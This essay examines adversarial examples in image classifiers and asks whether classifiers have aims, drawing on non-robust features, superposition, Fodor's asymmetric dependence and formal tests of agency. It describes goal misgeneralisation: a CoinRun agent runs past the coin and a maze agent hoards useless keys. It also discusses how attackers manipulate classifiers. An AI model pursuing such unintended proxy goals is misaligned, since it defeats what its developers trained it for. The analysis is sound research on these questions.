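An attacker who pushes a picture of a horse towards "cat" may also add faint traces of a visible cat. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88% with random labels. They are unlikely to explain the result with shifted labels, where faint traces of cats in pictures labelled "cat" had to compete with thousands of clear views of cats labelled "deer".

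Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the faint patterns from the training pictures. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the training picture. A network given ordinary training on the altered pictures was 48.2% accurate under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures.

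That part of the evidence has held up less well. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that training on the rebuilt pictures gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at a perturbation size of 8, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They believe the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features. Others have concluded that the weakness lies in the network as well as the pictures.

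### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random weights, kept the original label. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack of the same size did so 52.1% of the time.

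He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels using his own perturbations. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues.

| How the experimenters computed the perturbations | Second network gives the correct label | Second network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget of 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, against an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
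| Nakkiran, standard attack, L2 budget of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, perturbation size of 8 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, perturbations that do not transfer, size of 8 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's special perturbations learned the visible animals with their shifted labels and almost nothing else. With the standard attack at a perturbation size of 8, the second network followed the visible animals more often than the faint patterns, so a network does not always follow the patterns when the two conflict.

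Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns. Every picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A classifier that used only brightness would withstand any perturbation up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. A network that he stopped training after one pass through the pictures was robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

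Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, a point they had made in a footnote to the original paper. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples from which the second network learned nothing were also the ones that did not transfer.

Crawford and colleagues tried to find out how common each kind is. They call an example an adversarial bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing features of the data. To identify bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and scored each perturbation by how far it changed the copies' average answer. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed that answer as much as replacing the picture with an ordinary one with the other label. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploited a weakness peculiar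 to the attacked network.

On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs when the perturbations were small, and most used features when the perturbations were larger. Bugs were easy to undo. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer, while 95% of standard examples kept the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of example lie on a spectrum.

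The panda attack changed each pixel by only about one level, and bugs were common among small perturbations in these tests. But the tests used tiny pictures and a different network, so we can't tell from them which kind the panda attack is. Someone could find out by training several copies of GoogLeNet and running them on the altered photograph. If most of them classified it as a gibbon, the perturbation probably contained a pattern associated with gibbons.

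### Patterns that help only with labelling

Even a pattern that predicts labels may have little to do with animals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used three kinds of these networks, which learn to match two altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to remove noise from it. They trained all three, along with an ordinary classifier, on pictures made to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal activity to see how well that activity distinguished the labels.

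They divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on untouched pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features but only 0.31 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features taken from one kind of network were also less useful for training another kind. When the features came from a network that had learned by matching copies, another such network trained on them labeled 60% of pictures correctly, but an ordinary classifier labeled only 19% correctly. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways.

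Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training and not real features. This seems right about their general value, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with wrong labels, because a feature can help with classification without being useful for other tasks. Similarly, a worker in a sorting office may recognize one firm's letters by their slightly heavier envelopes, even though the weight wouldn't help her read them.

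The finding affects what the rival objective could be. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats non-robust features as useful predictors that people cannot recognise, perhaps because human eyesight is not sharp enough.

If that paper is right, a classifier might have found something about gibbons that we have missed. But Li and colleagues' results make it more likely that the classifier has instead found a way to get a low loss on a particular set of labelled photographs.

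### Crowded networks

A newer explanation of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it is a major cause, and perhaps the main one. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, so raising one feature also slightly raises the readings of others.

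The overlaps do little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.2. The "gibbon" reading then rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although none of those features represents a gibbon in the network.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In a full-sized image classifier, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. However, Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they could not measure how much of its fragility superposition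 causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for fragility, and as a complement to earlier explanations.

If superposition explains the panda, the classifier's "gibbon" reading was a false alarm, not the detection of a gibbon pattern. That fits a classifier pursuing its aim badly better than one succeeding at a different aim. To explain the experiment with wrong labels, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a second network can learn. But they did not run that experiment themselves.

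Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two explanations. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70. The attacker's budget works out at about 1 and no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could completely swamp any weak feature, which makes the result less surprising. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result, that ordinary training of a two-layer network on artificial data learns mainly the non-robust feature.

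### Relying on a feature without pursuing it

None of these critics has shown that classifiers ignore faint predictive patterns, and the experiment with shifted labels is hard to explain unless classifiers use them. But we can no longer assume that a given adversarial example exploits such a pattern. The best available sign that it does is transfer, when other networks give the example the same wrong label. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, one network's quirks would not explain why this often happens.

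Even if the altered panda image does contain a gibbon pattern and the classifier detected it, this wouldn't mean that the classifier's objective is to detect that pattern. A smoke alarm relies on particles in the air and responds to burnt toast as readily as to a fire, but we wouldn't say that its objective is to detect particles.

A behavioural objective requires less than that, since it only has to predict what the system does. Even so, "follow the faint patterns" predicts rather badly. In the experiment with shifted labels, the second network followed them on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, followed the visible content on 16.2%, and gave some other label on the remaining 40.1%. Ilyas and colleagues' own model of a classifier suggests why. It adds up all the features with a weight for each,

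$$C(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant, and nothing in the sum separates robust features from non-robust ones. If the classifier has an objective, it is unlikely to be concerned with faint patterns in particular.

"Give the label best supported by whatever predicted it in training" is a better candidate. A classifier with this objective would label the original photograph "panda" and the altered one "gibbon", if the alteration added a gibbon pattern. It could also make mistakes. Nakkiran's perturbations contain nothing that predicted the target label in training, so a classifier that gives that label fails by this standard too. But ascribing this objective to a classifier means little more than that its training worked. We could ascribe it to any accurate classifier, including one with no aim.

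### The agent that ran past the coin

A video-game experiment provides much clearer evidence of a different objective. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past pits and enemies to reach a coin.

 

In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for picking it up. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It avoided the enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

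This is a failure of objective because the agent was skilled. Every level has a different layout, so the agent needed a different sequence of moves each time, yet every sequence led to the same outcome. Langosco and colleagues count dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, which they could measure separately from missing the coin.

A classifier cannot provide this kind of evidence when it labels one picture, because it has no obstacle to get round. Its accuracy over thousands of photographs is no more likely to be luck than the agent's survival, but the classifier meets no obstacle in labelling any of them.

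We can see the CoinRun agent's objective because each button press changes the next screen, and the agent has to respond to the result. Its network, like the classifier, takes in pixels and returns an answer in a single pass, and one button press tells us as little about an objective as one label does. If an engineer connected an image classifier to a motorised camera that turned towards whatever raised the "panda" score, we could put a barrier in front of a panda and see whether the camera moved round it. The result would be evidence about the aim of the camera and classifier together.

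Even CoinRun left some doubt about what the objective was. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which supported "move right". The coin still had some effect, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

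### Pandas, or pandas and pictures like this

Tests like these can rule out rival objectives, but one kind of rival fits any result. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a bus so that a classifier labels it "panda". We could say that the classifier's objective is to detect pandas and it made a mistake, or that its objective is to detect anything that is either a panda or a picture altered in this way, and it made no mistake. Like the rival pairs of planner and reward, both descriptions fit every label the classifier has returned or will return.

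Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the rival description joins two alternatives with "or". It arises for theories that say a thought is about whatever causes it. If seeing a fox on a dark night makes someone think "dog", such a theory seems to imply that her thought means "dog or fox on a dark night". Her thought would then be true, and she could never mistake a fox for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives another example, in which either a dog or a blow to the head can cause the thought.

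Jerry Fodor proposed the best-known solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. He pointed out that foxes make people think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped producing the thought, foxes that look like dogs would stop too, but dogs would still produce it if people learned to tell foxes apart. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. The thought is therefore about dogs, and a fox that produces it causes an error.

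We can also apply Fodor's test to the altered bus. Adversarial training can largely stop a classifier from labelling altered buses "panda" while it goes on labelling pandas correctly. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5 from zero to 70.9%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures only from 95.3% to 90.8%. So the correct labelling does not seem to depend on the mistake, but the mistake does seem to depend on the correct labelling. If the engineers had used the label "teapot" for pandas throughout training, the classifier would presumably have labelled the same altered bus "teapot". By Fodor's test, the label "panda" is about pandas, and the classifier was wrong about the bus.

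Retraining gives us a different network, so this is only a rough version of the test. A more serious difficulty appears when we compare pandas with the features the classifier uses to detect them. If those features stopped producing the label, pandas would stop producing it too. But if every panda lost those features, a picture that had them would still be labelled "panda". Pandas produce the label only because the features do, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the label seems to be about the features. An ordinary classifier has only pixels to go on, whereas a person can recognise a panda from behind or from a keeper's description, so her thought does not depend on any one set of features.

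*Robustness without asymmetry*, a critique of Fodor's theory, argues that the disjunction problem is several related problems, which may not all have the same solution. The classifier seems to support this, because asymmetric dependence handles altered buses fairly well but features badly.

### What training history can settle

We can also apply Fodor's test to how a classifier learned, by asking which response it acquired because of which. 

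An ordinary classifier's training sample contains pandas but no altered buses, so its response to altered buses is a by-product of its response to pandas. Training therefore did not give it the objective "pandas or pictures altered like this". As with Dretske's account, it remains open whether the classifier responds to pandas or to the patterns that came with them.

In the experiment with shifted labels, the pictures labeled "cat" in the second network's training showed birds with a faint cat pattern on top. The network never saw a cat labeled "cat", yet it labels many ordinary cats correctly. It does so only because it first learned to respond to the pattern. By Fodor's test, "cat" is its label for the pattern, and it is right about cats only because they happen to have that pattern. One could object that the second network inherited the label's meaning from the first network, which supplied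 the pattern and had learned it from real cats. Whether this inheritance counts depends on how far back the relevant history goes.

Nakkiran describes how an attacker could perturb every training picture imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct. By Nakkiran's reasoning, the resulting classifier would give shifted labels to about 44% of ordinary pictures, calling cats "bird" and dogs "deer". Anyone who judged the training history by eye would see only correctly labelled animals, and would have no reason to suspect that "bird" had become a label for the faint pattern of a cat.

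Adversarial training makes it hardest to argue that a classifier is succeeding at a different objective, because it penalises the network for labelling an altered bus "panda". If the trained classifier still makes this mistake, we can't explain it by saying that training encouraged whatever produced the right labels on ordinary photographs. The remaining failures are therefore better candidates for an aim pursued badly than the failures that made adversarial examples famous, which came from classifiers trained without attacks.

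## How much weight do tests for objectives give to such failures?

Describing those remaining failures as an aim pursued badly assumes that the classifier has an aim. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether a system has one, mostly with animals, robots and game-playing programs in mind. Wrong labels carry some weight in tests based on how well an aim predicts what the system does, but they hardly matter in tests based on how the system works or how it learned.

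### Does the aim predict the label?

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict a system's behaviour from any of three stances. From the physical stance, we use the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it does what its designers meant it to do. From the intentional stance, we credit it with goals and information, and predict that it will do whatever is reasonable given those. The intentional stance usually works best against a chess computer, because a player can ask what a good reply would be, while tracing the currents through the circuits would take far too long. On this view, a system has an aim if ascribing the aim helps us predict what it does.

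The intentional stance works well for an image classifier on ordinary photographs. Someone who has never seen the weights can suppose that the classifier is trying to name the animal, predict "panda" for a photograph of a panda, and usually be right. The same supposition gives the wrong prediction for the altered panda. The classifier has not malfunctioned, since it multiplies and adds exactly as before, so Dennett's claim that we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance does not show that we must do the arithmetic to predict this label. If we knew that somebody had attacked the picture and wanted "gibbon", we could predict the label by taking the intentional stance towards the attacker.

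One misclassified photograph doesn't oblige us to stop treating the classifier as having an aim when we predict its answer to the next. If a chess computer has a bug that affects its castling, an opponent can predict when it will castle by looking at the code, and predict its other moves by asking what a good move would be. Whether to ascribe an aim to the classifier depends on how often doing so helps us predict its answers, and that depends on how many of the pictures somebody has altered to fool it.

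A failure can also lead us to a better account of a system's aim. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the CoinRun paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Supposing that the agent wanted keys predicts this behavior much better than supposing that it wanted to open chests. Nobody has found a similarly improved account of the panda classifier's aim. The hypothesis that it follows faint patterns correctly predicted fewer than half of the labels even for a network that had learned from such patterns.

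Critics usually complain that the intentional stance is too permissive, since it would let us describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees and believing that closing a switch will warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes the stricter condition that talk of aims must unify behaviour that a mechanistic account leaves disconnected. For example, an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything those activities share that the animal's other activities lack, except that they all get food.

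A classifier meets Bennett's condition better than a thermostat does, though not as well as an animal. Photographs of pandas in snow, up trees and behind bars have little in common as grids of numbers, but they are unified by the fact that they all show a panda. However, the classifier only returns a label, while an animal digs, climbs and waits for food, which gives us far more behavior to unify. The altered panda image is an exception to the unifying description of the classifier, much as a failed hunt is for the animal.

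### What one wrong label costs

We can put a number on how much a mistake counts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device explanation gives the mapping from inputs to outputs directly, and an agent explanation gives a goal and predicts mostly good choices. If the two start at even odds, then after behaviour $b$,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})}.$$

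One such test compared device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and coloured balloons. In the device explanations, the triangle reacted only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. In the agent explanations, it was heading for a balloon and made errors at some unknown rate. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device explanation was much more probable. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because a device's reactions would hardly ever have got it there. A triangle that moved at random was judged to be a device with 92% probability.

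Suppose a classifier chooses from ten labels, and the agent explanation is that it tries to give the correct one but errs 5% of the time. The rival device explanation is that it guesses at random. Each correct label is 9.5 times as likely if it is trying as if it is guessing, since 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5. Each wrong label is 18 times as likely if it is guessing, since trying would produce that particular wrong label with a probability of only 0.05 / 9. On a logarithmic scale, one mistake cancels about 1.3 correct labels:

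$$\frac{\ln 18}{\ln 9.5} = \frac{2.89}{2.25} \approx 1.3.$$

An attacker who fooled the classifier once would do very little to the odds after a thousand ordinary photographs.

A device explanation that lists the classifier's weights is stronger than one that guesses, because it predicts every label, including "gibbon" for the altered panda, but it is also much longer. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues halve a device's prior probability for every bit in its description. If the shortest program that reproduces the labels took up 20 megabytes, an invented figure, its prior probability would be halved 160 million times, a penalty of about 111 million nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

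The agent explanation takes about 0.31 nats for each ordinary photograph, because it doesn't predict which ones the classifier will get wrong. The device explanation would catch up after about 360 million photographs. If every picture were adversarial and every label wrong, the agent explanation would take 2.20 nats per picture, and the device explanation would catch up after about 50 million. But in that case the agent explanation would be hardly better than guessing, which takes 2.30 nats per picture.

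These calculations assume the observer already knows which label is correct. Orseau and colleagues see a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without searching, because its weights look like a huge arbitrary list and "it wants to win" is short. A rule book is enough to define winning at Go, but no comparable rule defines which grids of numbers show a panda, and an observer who had to write one out might need as many megabytes as the classifier does. The aim is a short explanation for us because we can already recognise pandas. Orseau and colleagues accept that their test depends on the observer's knowledge in this way, and they call their probability subjective.

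### Scoring a classifier in nats

The gains and losses from right and wrong labels average out, at 95% accuracy, to about 1.99 nats per picture. That average is an example of maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define as a formal version of Dennett's idea. To calculate it, we choose a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. For every level of success a system could reach, we take the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. We then pick whichever of those policies best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than uniform guessing does:

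$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ln \pi^*(D \mid \text{input}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ its choice, $k$ the number of options, and $\pi^*$ ranges over the maximally random policies. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 nats, while a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

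For a classifier, let the utility be 1 for a correct label and 0 for any other. The most random policy with a given accuracy divides its mistakes evenly among the wrong labels. The best predictor has the same accuracy $a$ as the classifier, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{MEG} = \ln k + a \ln a + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

With ten labels and 95% accuracy, the score is 1.99 nats out of a possible 2.30. Chance accuracy of 10% gives zero. The score doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed, so a classifier that labels every misread picture "gibbon" scores the same as an equally accurate one whose errors are spread evenly across the labels, although the first looks more like a system with a rival objective.

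Suppose an attacker draws one of the ten labels at random for each picture and can always make the classifier return that label by altering the picture. We can score the classifier for two aims, giving the correct label and giving the label drawn. The table varies only the share of pictures the attacker alters and keeps the classifier's weights fixed.

| Share of pictures attacked | Accuracy | Score for "give the correct label" | Score for "give the label drawn" |
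|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.99 | 0 |
| One in ten | 86.5% | 1.61 | 0.23 |
| Half | 52.5% | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| All | 10% | 0 | 2.30 |

On ordinary pictures, the classifier seems strongly directed at the correct label and not at all at the attacker's. When every picture is under attack, it gets the highest possible score for aiming at the attacker's label. If the score described an aim inside the classifier, that aim would have changed without any change to the classifier's workings. The score describes how well an aim predicts behaviour on the chosen inputs. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they spend their time in different situations.

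When a test gives a classifier a perfect score for producing the outputs an attacker wants, the score reflects the attacker's aim, not the classifier's. An attacker can reliably manipulate a classifier that isn't trying to help, just as a burglar with the right pick can open a lock.

The choice of inputs can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the best undefended classifier, with 99.5% accuracy, scores 2.26 nats for the goal of giving the correct label. The most robust one, with 93.6% accuracy, scores 1.92. Under attack at a perturbation size of 8, the robust classifier still gets 75.28% right and scores 1.20, while an undefended classifier's accuracy can fall to zero, which gives a score of 0.11. This score is slightly above zero because the measure counts a system that reliably avoids a goal as goal-directed, just like one that pursues it. MacDermott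 and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the choice of pictures. If the utility can depend only on the label, a function that always answers "cat" gets 2.30 for the aim of saying "cat", while an accurate classifier that returns all ten labels equally often gets zero for every aim of this kind. If the utility can also depend on the whole picture, every classifier that returns a fixed label for each picture gets 2.30 for some aim, even one that looks up its labels in a table filled in at random. MacDermott and colleagues say that the measure would reveal little about a language model if applied to the model's text output. Their solution is to measure effects further downstream. But a classifier has few effects of its own beyond the label, and most of what happens next depends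 on the program around it.

A classifier's behaviour on ordinary photographs is enough to attribute a behavioural objective to it. Including adversarial attacks in the test lowers its score by an amount that depends on how many we choose to include.

### What if its labels had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that we can mistake luck for purpose if we look only at what a system does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

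Their example is also a mouse. It stands on the middle one of three squares, with ice underfoot, so that it goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and choosing left gets it with a probability of 0.30. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it switches. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The switching is evidence that the mouse chose its direction for the sake of the cheese.

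Suppose a program files photographs in folders according to a classifier's labels, and somebody swaps the panda and gibbon folders. A clerk who wanted every picture in the right place would start labelling pandas "gibbon" once she knew, but the classifier would keep returning "panda". Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat would not adapt if somebody turned its heater into a cooler, and that most programs trained by reinforcement learning would not adapt to such changes once training has ended and their weights are fixed.

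Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict if the system includes the process that made it. Engineers who knew about the swapped folders could retrain the classifier on labels that sent each picture to the right place, and its answers would change. The classifier together with its training would then count as an agent. They take this to show that simple systems get much of their direction from whatever created them.

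Adversarial images have no bearing on this test. An adversarial image changes what the classifier receives on one occasion, whereas the test changes what the classifier's answers bring about and allows it time to adapt. Even a classifier that no attack could fool would keep giving the same answers after that change, and so would keep filing pandas with the gibbons.

People pass the test even when they are fooled. If Elsayed and colleagues had swapped the "cat" and "dog" buttons and told the participants, a person who mistook an altered cat for a dog would have pressed the new "dog" button. Her answer would still be wrong, but her switch to the new button would show what she was trying to do.

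KataGo probably passes too, within limits. Its weights are as fixed as a classifier's, but its search works out where each move leads, so changing the rules the search follows would change the moves it chooses. The network that guides the search adapts less well, as its predictions in the "gift" positions showed.

MacDermott and colleagues object to the adaptation test because Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs somebody to divide the variables into ordinary ones, such as where the cheese is today, and mechanisms, such as how likely the cheese is to be on the right. The same mouse can be drawn with or without separate mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the drawing that has them. This choice hardly matters for the classifier, because once training is over, nothing that happens to its labels can change how it produces them.

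### Does the classifier search?

Another way to avoid mistaking luck for purpose is to examine how a system works internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether it does this depends on its internal structure, so nobody can tell from its behaviour alone. The paper gives image classifiers as an example of systems that training has optimised but that do not, in general, optimise anything themselves.

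A classifier scores every label, and the program around it picks the highest-scoring one. Hubinger and colleagues evidently don't mean this to count as searching, though it might seem to fit a literal reading of their definition. The reason may be that the network never tries out a label to find how good it is, the way a chess program tries out a move.

The phrase "in general" allows for exceptions. Some networks have learned to carry out optimisation steps, and a classifier might in principle do the same, for example by forming several interpretations of a picture and keeping the one that fits best. The networks with feedback, which reconstruct a picture and classify it again, partly do this by design. Somebody would have to examine a particular classifier's computation to find out whether it does anything similar. Fooling it wouldn't help, because a search can go wrong as easily as a single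 pass can.

The program that attacks the classifier comes much closer to meeting the definition than the classifier does. A multi-step attack represents its objective as a loss and tries successive sets of pixel values to optimize it. The training program also qualifies, since it searches through possible weights. In the example of the panda image misclassified as a gibbon, only the classifier fails the test.

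Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how much the test shows. They assume that searching gives a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether searching is necessary or sufficient for that. If it isn't necessary, a classifier could fail the test and still have an aim. They also allow that almost anything has a behavioural objective of a sort, though a bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap.

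### Learning from what happens next

The philosopher Patrick Butlin asks how a system came to behave as it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he points out that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, would count as an agent on Dretske's account, since training gave its inner signals control over the label because of what they indicated.

Butlin takes this as a reason for a stricter test, because he thinks that AlexNet "does not pursue any goal". In his view, having a goal takes more than a function. The system must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later.

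Reinforcement learning can give rise to behaviour of this kind. Butlin's example is a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and corrects the estimate after each move by a fraction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the situation that follows, $a'$ the best action there, and $\gamma$ a discount for delay. Suppose a move earns nothing, leads to a situation worth 10, and has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the correction is 0 + 9 − 5 = 4, so the estimate goes up although the score did not. Over many games, credit passes back from the points to the moves that made them possible, and the program learns to make a move for the sake of a later one.

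AlexNet cannot learn anything like this. During training, its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and the feedback gives the right answer for each photograph separately. Butlin adds that even if its labels did affect later pictures, its learning method would not take this into account. So connecting AlexNet to a motorised camera would not be enough for him unless it also learned from where the camera's movements led.

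Whether a model behaves instrumentally seems to depend less on the name of its training method than on the situation it is trained in. Engineers could train a classifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct label and each photograph drawn independently of the last. By Butlin's reasoning, it still wouldn't behave instrumentally, because its labels wouldn't affect what came later. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is a harder case, because what it writes becomes part of its later input. If its makers also rewarded it for the final answer, it might learn to write a step for the sake of what that step made possible.

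This test gives fragility no weight either. If an imperceptible change to an Atari game's screen made the program playing it steer into a wall, the program would still have learned to make moves for the sake of later points. Even a classifier with perfect robust accuracy would have learned only to match labels to pictures one at a time.

Later proposals mostly concern other systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) offers a practical vocabulary for AI systems that engineers call agents, and sets aside the deeper question of what agency is. It returns to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 criteria for a "weak" notion of agency: autonomy, interacting with other agents, perceiving and responding to the environment in good time, and taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. An image classifier perceives and responds, in a sense,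 but it never takes the initiative. Robustness would make its responses more reliable but would not help it meet the other criteria.

### The same tests on a classifier that nobody could fool

To find out how much a test depends on fragility, we can imagine a classifier that works the same way but resists every attack, and ask whether it would get a different verdict. The table also includes a verdict on KataGo, which is fragile but clearly has an aim.

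| Test | Ordinary classifier | One that no attack could fool | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Has an aim, weakly, on ordinary pictures | Has the same aim on attacked pictures too | Has an aim |
| Agent or device | Agent, if the observer can already tell the right label | The same, by a wider margin | Agent |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | High on ordinary pictures, near zero under constant attack | High on both | High against ordinary opponents |
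| Adaptation | Not an agent without its training | No change | Probably an agent |
| Internal search | Not an optimiser | No change | Optimiser |
| Instrumental learning | Not an agent | No change | Agent |

Adversarial fragility would matter only to tests that otherwise count an ordinary classifier as having an aim. Those tests already allow for mistakes, because otherwise they would rule out a mouse that seeks cheese but sometimes turns away from it. The other tests don't count the classifier as having an aim, because its labels have no consequences that it could learn from or take into account.

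A stricter test could give fragility more weight by scoring each system only on the most damaging inputs an attacker can find. An undefended classifier would score almost nothing for giving the correct label, and the best defended one would score the 1.20 nats it gets under attack. We couldn't score people at all, since nobody can compute such inputs for them. KataGo would hardly count as trying to win if we judged it by its games against the ring adversary.
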